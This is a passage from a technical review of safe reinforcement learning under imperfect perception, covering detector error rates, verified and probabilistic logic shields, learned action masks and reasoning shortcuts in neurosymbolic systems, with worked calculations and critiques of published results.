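Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate how such errors affect a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is standing there, and must not stop otherwise. At every step, the detector reports a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. When there is a pedestrian, it reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, another object with probability 2/15 and nothing with probability 3/15. The car slows down if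 the detector reports a pedestrian or another object, and speeds up if it reports nothing.

Suppose the car starts at ten cells per step and has just enough room to stop if it slows down at each of the next ten steps. Either "pedestrian" or "object" will do for the first nine steps, but the last report must be "pedestrian". If the errors are independent, the car stops in time with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \cdot \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09.$$

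(The paper prints 0.895 by mistake.) A slow car has far better chances because it can make up for a wrong report at the next step. But even a car that moves one cell per step has a 2/15 probability of stopping for a harmless object. Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's balance between the two errors. When the detector found more of the pedestrians, the car also stopped more often when there was no pedestrian, so neither extreme satisfied all the requirements.

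### How misses add up

Suppose an agent faces a hazard $n$ times in an episode and would run into it every time unless the shield intervened. If the detector misses each hazard with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one accident is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Miss rate | 10 hazards | 100 hazards | 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
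| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A trained agent that avoids most hazards by itself would do much better, but safe exploration is mainly about untrained agents.

Taking several readings before acting can reduce the risk of acting on a wrong one. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The camera provides 12 images in the time available, and the system raises the alarm if the detector finds the sign in at least six of them. The system must not fail to confirm a sign in more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Even a detector that misses the sign in 10 per cent of images meets this requirement if the misses are independent, because the probability of seven or more misses is about 1 in 20,000. Proving that a detector is this accurate is harder. Pai calculates that engineers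 need about 26,000 independent test images to measure its error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next one too. In the extreme case, detection succeeds or fails in all 12 images together, and the system fails 10 per cent of the time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so failures are correlated over time.

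Correlation between detection errors can greatly change the risk of a crash. Suppose a detector misses a van in 1 per cent of images, and the car crashes only if the detector misses it three times in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is one in a million. If each miss carries over to the next image with a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of three in a row is $0.01 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.8 per cent, although the average miss rate is the same. Where a single miss is enough to cause an accident, as in the table, correlation makes accidents less likely, because the misses are concentrated in fewer episodes.

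Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that losing track of an object for a long time may matter more than the average error. They tested a driving program in a simulator with artificial missed detections, setting their average rate and duration separately. *The missing link* (2021) gives another example of errors that are dangerous only in sequence. If a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, the driving program may misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it.

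### An object detector with verified rules

Hunt and colleagues were among the first to combine formally verified safety rules with a policy that learns from images. Before reinforcement learning starts, they train a network to find the objects that matter for safety. This requires only one picture of each object and one of the background, because a program creates the training images by pasting the objects in random places.

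During reinforcement learning, the detector turns each image into a list of positions. A monitor checks the agent's proposed action against this list and, if the action is unsafe, replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The policy network receives the whole image, so it can also learn about objects that affect only the reward without needing labels for them.

The monitor's rules come from a mathematical proof. The researchers describe how the objects move, using differential equations where necessary, and which actions the agent may take. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, then verifies that these actions never lead to a collision. Their simplest example is a point moving along a line towards an obstacle. It may choose acceleration $a$ if

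$$2B(d-\epsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv),$$

where $d$ is the measured distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $B$ the strongest braking, $T$ the longest time until the next decision and $\epsilon$ a margin for errors in the measured positions. The condition ensures that the point can still stop if it accelerates until the next decision and then brakes. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, a decision every half second and a margin of 1 metre, it may keep its speed only if the measured distance is more than 16 metres. It covers 5 metres before the next decision and 10 while braking, and the last metre is the margin.

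The margin protects against errors in an obstacle's position, but not against the detector missing the obstacle altogether. The safety theorem assumes that the detector finds every relevant object and places it within $\epsilon$ of its true position. In practice, the detector lists an object only if its score is at least 0.5. An obstacle that scores 0.49 is left out, so the monitor doesn't stop the agent from driving into it. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". The bound on position errors may be, but it is much harder to ensure that a detector finds every relevant object.

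They tested the method on four simple simulated tasks:

- In XO, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles.
- In cruise control, it follows another vehicle without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In goal finding, it has to reach a target without touching any obstacles.
- In "pointmesses", it earns rewards for cleaning up messes. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, so the agent can gain by causing accidents and cleaning up after them.

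The table compares plain PPO with PPO under the monitor. Each number is the median of at least four runs, and the counts of unsafe actions cover all of training.

| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward with monitor | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
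| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The monitor prevented every unsafe action with almost no loss of reward, although neither agent learned the last two tasks well. These tasks were easy for the detector, since each object always had the same size and looked like the picture used to create the training images. The results show that verified rules can work with images when the detector is nearly perfect, but not what happens when it misses an object.

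### Calculating with probabilities

Thresholding a detector's scores at 0.5 discards information, because a score of 0.51 then counts as a certain hazard and 0.49 as no hazard. The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues instead use the detector's probabilities to calculate how safe each action is.

The calculation uses ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. In their driving example, a neural network looks at the image and estimates a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle ahead, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. According to one of the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle leads to a crash with a probability of 0.9. ProbLog goes through the possible combinations of true and false facts and adds up the probabilities of those in which the car is safe. For accelerating, the result is

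$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, \text{accelerate}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28.$$

The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the action's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

If every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe, this is an ordinary action mask. The next table applies the formula to the policy in the driving example, assuming that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking and doing nothing are always safe.

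| Action | Probability before | Safety | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The shield makes accelerating towards a probable obstacle less likely but does not forbid it, and it is still the most likely action. A policy with a strong preference can largely override the shield. If the policy gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.99 and "brake" 0.01, the car still accelerates 97 per cent of the time. Chatterji and Acar (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of shield makes the policy safer in expectation but does not guarantee safety at individual steps.

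A shield with a threshold of 0.5 would forbid accelerating in this example, but it would ignore an obstacle with a probability of 0.4. The probabilistic shield would make steering towards that obstacle less likely.

### The safety loss

Since unsafe actions can get through, training may reinforce them. If the car accelerates, happens not to crash and earns a high reward, the policy gradient makes accelerating more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the gradient of the shielded policy:

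$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^+(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta^+}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\Psi_t$ is an estimate of the return. The second term increases the safety of the shielded policy, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that term. The paper has a minus sign before $\alpha$, which is correct only if the second term is a loss to be minimised. ProbLog calculates the safety of every available action, so the policy can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

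Like a penalty in the reward, this term involves a trade-off, and somebody has to choose $\alpha$. Values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best in the experiments. A value of 5 lowered the reward on all six tasks and often increased violations.

### What the proofs cover

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe. Let $p_a$ be the safety of action $a$. The safety of the shielded policy is then

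$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s) = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p_a^2}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p_a} \ge \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p_a,$$

because the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. The improvement equals the variance of $p_a$ under the policy divided by its mean. In the driving example, safety rises from 0.52 to 0.68. If all actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

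All of these quantities come from the detector's probabilities and the written rules, so the theorem shows that the policy becomes safer according to the program, but not necessarily on the road. If the detector reports a van on the left when it is on the right, reweighting makes the car more likely to hit it. The convergence claim, which concerns the policy mismatch discussed earlier, holds only with perfect safety information.

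### Results with noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three games, with two versions of each. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. Pacman is similar, but the fires move. In Car Racing, a car has to stay on the track. They compared the method with plain PPO and with the shield of Hunt and colleagues, which they implemented as a rejecting shield that rounds each sensor reading to true or false. They also tested a variant that accepts any action with a small probability. The table shows violations during training with noisy sensors, averaged over five runs. Yang and colleagues scaled the numbers to between 0 and 1 separately for each task.

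| Task | PPO | Rejecting shield | Rejecting shield with random acceptance | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random action effects | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

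On average, the violation score was 0.78 for PPO, 0.55 for the rejecting shield and 0.33 for the probabilistic one. (The percentages in the paper's text, including the 25.7 per cent quoted earlier, seem to be differences on this scale and not relative reductions.)

The probabilistic shield was clearly safer than the rejecting one, but probably not because it handled uncertain readings better. The gap was just as large with perfect sensors, where the rejecting shield scored 0.58 and the probabilistic one 0.34. Much of that gap came from Car Racing, where the rules leave out the car's inertia, so an agent that obeys them strictly can still slide onto the grass. With perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to more violations there than no shield. The probabilistic shield's advantage in Car Racing must come from how the agent learns, including the safety loss.

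In the simpler version of Stars, reweighting without the safety loss prevented all violations when the sensors were perfect. With noisy sensors, its violation score rose to 0.29, while the rejecting shield's stayed at zero. The agent with reweighting alone also earned by far the highest reward, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 under the rejecting shield. This fits the calculation above, in which a policy that strongly prefers a rewarding action largely overrides the shield. Adding the safety loss lowered the violation score to 0.01 and the reward to 0.74.

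The sensors were not very noisy. Yang and colleagues trained them on 2,000 or 3,000 images per game and report an accuracy above 99 per cent on 100 validation images. If they counted accuracy by image, the sensors made no errors on those 100 images, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The earlier table shows that even a 1 per cent error rate can cause an accident in most episodes if the agent relies on the sensors a hundred times.

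### Facts that are not independent

ProbLog treats probabilistic facts as independent unless the program defines dependencies between them. This assumption can matter when a rule combines several uncertain facts, but not when it uses only one, as in the driving example.

The Car Racing rules contain such a case. Under these rules, accelerating takes the car onto the grass if there is grass on exactly one side. Suppose a blurred image shows that one side is grass and the other is track, but not which is which, so the network gives each side a 0.5 probability of being grass. Accelerating is certainly unsafe, because exactly one side is grass either way. But the program treats the two sides as independent, so it calculates the probability that exactly one is grass as $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. It therefore computes a safety of 0.5 when the correct value is 0.

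van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, point out that this limitation matters when a self-driving car's view is partly blocked. Separate probabilities for each fact cannot express "one or the other, but not both", however good the network is. Marra and colleagues reply to a common criticism by noting that independence is a modelling choice and that other models can represent dependent facts. In ProbLog, the programmer can declare "grass on the left only" and "grass on the right only" as mutually exclusive alternatives and have the network estimate a probability for each. But somebody has to anticipate which facts depend on each other, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact.

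The facts in one image are also related to those in earlier images. A probabilistic logic shield of this kind evaluates each image separately, so when a truck hides a van, the shield makes no use of an image from a moment earlier in which the van was clearly visible. Belief tracking can correct this by combining observations over time.

### Calibration and rules

The calculation also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that an obstacle is present in about 80 per cent of the cases where the network gives it a probability of 0.8. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. Suppose the network gives a van a probability of 0.05 in a certain kind of fog, but half of such images contain a van. The program then rates accelerating as 95.5 per cent safe, although the true figure is 55 per cent. Yang and colleagues report the accuracy of their sensors but not their calibration.

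They trained their sensors on labelled images. A network can be harder to calibrate if it learns the facts indirectly, from whether the outcomes satisfy logical rules. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove that, with this kind of training, the usual loss functions make networks with independent outputs overconfident (*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*). Masks learned from reports of broken rules could also be overconfident. One response is to put confidence bounds on the readings, as *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does.

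Someone has to supply the numbers in the rules. The safety of 0.28 depends as much on the 0.9 in the crash rule as on the network's 0.8, and the right number for the crash rule is presumably higher at high speed than at low speed. A rule can also leave out something essential, such as inertia in Car Racing, and then even perfect readings don't help.

### The cost of looking further ahead

Most of the rules in these experiments cover a single step. A longer look-ahead needs more sensors, because hazards further away can arrive in time, and a much larger calculation. ProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that it can evaluate repeatedly. Yang and colleagues measured how this circuit grows in Pacman:

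| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27 s | not tested |

Looking further ahead helps, but looking four steps ahead is already far too slow for training. The program also needs rules for how the ghosts move, which are part of the environment model that the method was meant to avoid.

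*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) keeps the reweighting but replaces the one-step safety of an action with the probability of staying safe for a longer period if a backup policy takes over after that action.

### Learning the safety of whole manoeuvres

Ascari and colleagues extend probabilistic logic shields to longer manoeuvres without needing a model of the environment. Their agent chooses among options, which are fixed behaviours that last for several steps, such as "drive left to the next junction". An option $o$ has its own policy $\pi_o$ for choosing individual actions and a probability $\beta_o(s')$ of ending when it reaches state $s'$. The safety of an option is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over all the ways the option may unfold. For example, a manoeuvre with 20 steps that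 are each 99 per cent safe is 82 per cent safe.

Calculating this average directly would require the transition probabilities, but the definition also has a recursive form:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over the action $a$ that the option takes in $s$ and the next state $s'$. The first factor is the one-step safety from the logic program. If the option ends in $s'$, nothing more can go wrong during this manoeuvre. If it continues, the product also includes the safety of the remaining steps.

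A second network, the safety critic, learns these values much as Q-learning learns returns. After each step, it moves its estimate for $s$ towards the bracketed expression, using the observed next state and its current estimate for that state. The shield then reweights the options by their estimated safety, as the original method reweights actions.

Ascari and colleagues prove that if no option can last longer than $N$ steps, the recursion has exactly one solution, and applying it $N$ times gives this solution from any starting values. The proof uses the true average over next states, so it doesn't show how accurate a neural network will be after learning from a limited number of steps.

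The solution does not depend on how the agent chooses among options, so the critic can learn from data collected by any policy that chooses among them. Ascari and colleagues tested a critic trained beforehand and one that learns along with the agent. They do not state whether the violation counts include accidents that occurred while the earlier data was being collected, so the results for the pretrained critic may leave out some accidents.

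### Results in LogiCity

The experiments used two maps in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns a reward only for reaching its destination. During school time, pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger map (43 by 43 cells) also has a military zone that the agent must never enter, and the only safe route is a long detour. On the smaller map (23 by 23 cells), the agent has a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its last action instead of the one it chose, so it has to turn away from the pedestrians early.

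Each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. The table shows how much the option shield reduced total violations during training compared with three other methods.

| Compared with | Map | Pretrained critic | Critic learning with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | large | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | small | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
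| Options with penalties in the reward | small | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| One-step probabilistic logic shield | small | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The agents with the option shield also learned to reach the destination quickly on both maps. On the large map, the agent with a one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach its destination. The shield may have little to do with that failure, because plain PPO without options failed there too. Options make the search much shorter, since the agent chooses a direction only once per junction. The small map gives a fairer comparison, because all the methods solved the task there. The critic rated driving up from the centre of that map, towards the pedestrians, as unsafe, which warned the agent well before the one-step rules would have.

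Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors free of noise. One-step safety in their tests is therefore always 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty comes from random repetition of actions on the small map. The experiments show that a critic can learn the long-term consequences of one-step rules, but they do not show whether it can still do so when the detector makes mistakes.

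Noisy sensors would also violate an assumption behind the product in the definition, that the safety of each step is independent of the others once the states and actions are fixed. Suppose the detector gives a distant shape a 10 per cent probability of being an obstacle, and the program counts this risk at each of five steps. The product is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. But the shape is an obstacle either at all five steps or at none, so if the car would crash only when the shape is an obstacle, the manoeuvre is 90 per cent safe. Here the error makes the agent too cautious. But if the detector misses a real obstacle at all five steps, the critic learns from the same wrong readings and rates a dangerous manoeuvre as safe.

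## Learning symbols and action masks from violation feedback

Han and colleagues' Neuro-symbolic Action Masking (NSAM) learns to recognize what is in a scene from a single signal per step, which indicates whether the agent has broken a rule. It doesn't need the images with labeled obstacles that are used to train the sensors of a probabilistic logic shield.

The user supplies a list of propositions, a precondition for each action, and a domain constraint $\phi$, which is a formula that every legal state satisfies. In Visual Sudoku, the agent sees the board as an image of handwritten digits and writes one digit per step. There is one proposition for each cell and digit, such as "the top left cell contains a 1". For example, the domain constraint excludes any board where a cell contains both a 1 and a 2.

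### Building the constraint into the output

A network that estimates each proposition separately may predict that a cell contains both a 1 and a 2. NSAM prevents this with a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a circuit that assigns a probability to every combination of truth values and gives zero to those that violate the constraint.

Han and colleagues illustrate it with the constraint $(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2) \lor p_3$. Suppose a signal has two lamps, which are either both lit or both dark unless the signal is faulty. Then $p_1$ means "the left lamp is lit", $p_2$ "the right lamp is lit" and $p_3$ "the signal is faulty". The constraint allows six of the eight combinations and excludes the two in which the lamps differ without a fault.

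Before training, a compiler turns the constraint into a circuit of AND and OR gates in which at most one input of each OR gate can be true. If the compiler groups the two lamps together, the top OR gate has two branches:

$$\big[(p_1 \leftrightarrow p_2) \land \top\big] \;\lor\; \big[(p_1 \not\leftrightarrow p_2) \land p_3\big].$$

In the first branch the lamps agree, and the symbol $\top$ means that $p_3$ may be true or false. In the second branch the lamps differ, so $p_3$ must be true. The diagram needs one probability for each of its four choices. Suppose the lamps agree with probability 0.6. If they agree, both are lit with probability 0.75, and the signal is faulty with probability 0.2. If they differ, each lamp is equally likely to be the lit one. The probability of a complete combination is the product of the probabilities along its path. For two lit lamps and no fault, it is $0.6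 \times 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.36$.

| Left lamp lit | Right lamp lit | Signal faulty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.36 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.09 |
| no | no | no | 0.12 |
| no | no | yes | 0.03 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.20 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.20 |
| yes | no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |

A neural network $g$, the gating function, takes the image as input and sets these four numbers. The last two rows remain at zero regardless of its output.

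The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints, but the compiler has to build it only once. After that, finding the most likely combination takes time proportional to the diagram's size. The largest Visual Sudoku, a 5 by 5 grid, has 125 propositions and a constraint with 782 clauses.

A drawback is that the diagram can't represent a state that breaks the constraint. When the agent has written a second 1 in the same row, the diagram assigns the true board a probability of zero, so the program will always misread it. This hardly matters if the game ends there, but a robot that has broken a rule still has to get out of the unsafe state.

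### Training on violations

After each step, the program stores the image $s$, the action $a$ and a label $y$. The label is 1 if the states before and after the action both satisfy the domain constraint, and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues suggest that a person or an automatic detector could supply the label.

To learn from this label, the program first computes the probability that the action's precondition $\varphi_a$ held. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations $m$ that satisfy the precondition:

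$$\hat{P}(a \mid s) = \sum_{m \models \varphi_a} \Pr(m \mid g(s)).$$

The loss is the usual cross-entropy for a yes-or-no prediction:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log \hat{P}(a \mid s) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\hat{P}(a \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the action "proceed" requires a signal without a fault. According to the table, this precondition holds with probability $0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48$. If the agent proceeds and breaks a rule, training shifts probability towards the four possible rows with a fault. The label does not indicate which of the four is correct, so the network can only learn this from other actions whose preconditions mention the lamps.

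One label can affect several actions because preconditions share propositions. Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single forbidden move. PPO-Lagrangian learned to avoid only that move, while NSAM lowered the probability of that move and three others, because the facts that explained the failure also ruled out those three.

### The most likely state and the mask

When the agent chooses an action, the program finds the single most likely combination and checks every precondition against it, instead of using $\hat{P}$. The results form an ordinary action mask, which forbids actions outright, whereas a probabilistic logic shield only makes them less likely.

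Using only the most likely combination can make the mask permit unsafe actions. In the table, that combination has two lit lamps and no fault, so the mask permits "proceed". But the rows with a fault have a total probability of 0.52, so by the network's estimate the action is more likely forbidden than permitted. The problem can get worse with more propositions. Suppose an action is safe only if ten cells are all free of hazards, and each cell independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The most likely combination has no hazards, so the mask permits the action, although the probability of at least one hazard is 65 per cent. The program already computes $\hat{P}$ during training, so it could avoid this by permitting an action only when $\hat{P}$ is high enough.

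Training alternates between the two networks. At the end of each episode, PPO updates the policy while the gating function stays fixed. Every 1,000 steps, the gating function gets 1,000 updates on batches of 128 stored examples. Han and colleagues argue that each network helps the other, because better masks lead to more informative episodes, which improve the masks.

However, the mask limits what the program can learn about its mistakes. If the program wrongly permits an action, the agent will eventually try it, break a rule and produce a correct label. But if the program wrongly forbids an action, the agent doesn't try it, so only labels for other actions or similar images can correct the error.

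### Results on sixteen tasks

Han and colleagues tested NSAM on four kinds of puzzle, with four tasks of each kind and five training runs per task. Sudoku and Visual Sudoku used boards from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 cells. In N-Queens, the agent places between 4 and 10 queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In graph colouring, it colours the nodes of a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour.

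The violation rate is the share of training episodes with at least one forbidden action. The table shows the largest task of each of the first three kinds and the last of the four graphs. KCAC uses decision diagrams to encode which actions can be combined.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | KCAC | Probabilistic logic shield | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
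| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 88.5% | 53.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 queens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Graph colouring, graph 4 | 100% | 100% | 85.4% | 11.2% | 0.2% |

NSAM had the lowest violation rate on all sixteen tasks, at most 6.1 per cent, and no other method earned a higher final reward on any of them. The other two baselines, Rainbow (a Q-learning method) and RC-PPO (a cost-based method), also violated the rules in most episodes of the larger tasks.

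The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one forbidden move, so it tends to be higher for longer games. An agent that makes one forbidden move in every game of 25 moves has a violation rate of 100 per cent, the same as an agent that makes only forbidden moves. The table therefore doesn't show whether the penalties reduced the number of violations within an episode.

The methods also started with different knowledge. PPO and Rainbow had neither the rules nor the labels. PPO-Lagrangian and RC-PPO received a cost of 1 for each violation, which is the same information as NSAM's labels, but they didn't have the preconditions. KCAC was given information about valid combinations of actions but not about how each action depends on the state. Only the probabilistic logic shield used comparable rules, but Han and colleagues don't mention whether its sensors learned from labelled images.

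Most of the gap between NSAM and PPO therefore comes from NSAM having the rules. Once an agent has the preconditions of Sudoku, it only needs to read the digits to avoid illegal moves. It would have been useful to compare NSAM with an agent that has an oracle mask, to measure how much misread digits hurt performance, and with one that has an ordinary digit classifier, to measure how much is lost by learning without labelled digits.

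NSAM seems to have had difficulty with images on the largest board. On boards of up to 4 by 4 cells, its final reward was at most 0.2 lower in Visual Sudoku than in ordinary Sudoku. On the 5 by 5 board, it was 0.8 in Visual Sudoku and 2.7 in ordinary Sudoku. The violation rate doesn't reflect this problem, perhaps because wrongly forbidding a legal move lowers the reward without breaking a rule.

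When Han and colleagues replaced the decision diagram with an ordinary three-layer network in another test, the agent's performance became highly unstable. This supports using the diagram, which excludes impossible boards from the start, whereas an ordinary network has to learn to avoid them from the same few labels.

### How safe the training is

The agent has to break rules to learn to recognise when they apply. The network that produces the mask is untrained until its first update after 1,000 steps, which is at least 40 games of 5 by 5 Sudoku at no more than 25 moves each. Han and colleagues report that violations were more frequent early on but quickly fell to near zero. Even a rate of 2.5 per cent, however, means 250 violations in 10,000 episodes. This is acceptable for a puzzle or a simulator, but not for a robot working next to people.

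Learning from violations also requires a way to detect them. In Sudoku, a program with access to the true board can do this. A car can detect a collision with a simple sensor, but it has no comparable sensor for violations of rules such as "do not drive in a cycle lane".

The proofs that learning converges under a fixed shield don't apply to NSAM, because its mask changes during training. PPO's gradient is still correct for the current mask, but each update of the gating function changes the problem the policy has to solve. Han and colleagues don't prove that the two networks converge together.

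The preconditions also look only one step ahead, so the agent can still fill in a Sudoku legally until no legal move is left.

### Consistent symbols with the wrong meaning

Even if the network predicts every label correctly, its symbols may not mean what the rules take them to mean. Suppose a robot may move forward only if there is neither lava nor an obstacle ahead, and the domain constraint states that a cell never contains both. The robot tries to move forward in front of lava, obstacles and free cells, and always receives the correct label. Four ways of reading the scene fit these labels perfectly. They make no difference to the mask until an engineer adds an action "push", which requires an obstacle and no lava:

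| Reading of real lava | Reading of real obstacles | Effect of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| lava | obstacle | works as intended |
| obstacle | lava | permits pushing into lava, forbids pushing obstacles |
| lava | lava | forbids all pushing |
| obstacle | obstacle | permits pushing into lava |

Researchers call the three wrong readings reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can classify all pedestrians as red lights and still make the car stop every time it should. If engineers reuse this network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians in an emergency.

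Marconato and colleagues show how to count such solutions. Let $g$ be the true facts, $\beta(g)$ the label that follows from them, and $\alpha$ a map from the true facts to the network's reading. If each image determines the facts and the facts determine the label, the number of deterministic readings that fit perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the data}\big].$$

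One of these readings is correct, and the others are shortcuts. The sum is four for the robot, and more examples of the same situations don't reduce it.

In one of their tests, a network had to infer three bits from the parity of their sum (whether it is odd or even). Each of the eight combinations of bits has the same parity as three others, so the network can map it to any of four combinations. This gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ mappings that always produce the correct parity, even though the data contained every combination. The researchers examined 30 nearly perfect training runs for each of three methods, and every run had learned a shortcut.

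Sudoku is less ambiguous because each action names a digit. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 2, it predicts that the agent may write another 1 next to it, and the first attempt to do so reveals the mistake. Some ambiguity remains, though. On a 2 by 2 board, a 1 in the top left corner prevents the agent from writing a 1 in the top right or bottom left corner, and so does a 1 in the bottom right corner. With the preconditions that Han and colleagues give, these two boards get the same labels. Confusing them doesn't change the mask, so it does no harm until a new rule depends on the digit's exact position, such as a ban on overwriting digits.

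*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a simpler shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. NSAM's labels counteract this as long as the training data contain enough violations, because a network that never predicts a hazard can't account for moves that broke a rule.

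### Finding and removing shortcuts

Engineers can check a set of rules for ambiguity before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to search for alternative meanings that satisfy the same rules. In its first example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two also add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these rules. Fixing the meaning of one output leaves two assignments, and also fixing an output from the other pair leaves only the correct one.

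The ambiguity comes from symmetries in the rules, and these can be hard to notice. In a second example, each of three digits must be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks this rule, but shifting all three by one doesn't, so three assignments fit. Here, one label is enough to identify the correct assignment.

Deciding whether a set of rules has only one possible meaning is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. On eight benchmarks, however, the search took at most about half a second. For two driving benchmarks with 21 outputs, it found at least 10,000 alternative meanings, the limit set for the search. The researchers derived the constraints for these two benchmarks from a few invented examples, so complete training data might exclude many of the alternatives. To remove all the alternatives from one benchmark, the program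 had to fix the meanings of all 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying every output by hand.

Marconato and colleagues compare several ways to prevent shortcuts, which would affect the lava example differently:

- Training on several tasks with the same symbols removes readings that fit only one of them. If the robot can push from the beginning, only the correct reading fits all the labels, but it has to push into lava to find this out.
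- Labelled images of lava and obstacles determine the meanings without any violations, but somebody has to label them.
- A second network can try to reconstruct the image from the symbols. This discourages the program from giving lava and obstacles the same name, but not from swapping the names.
- A restricted architecture can reduce the number of possible readings, for example by using the same network for every digit.

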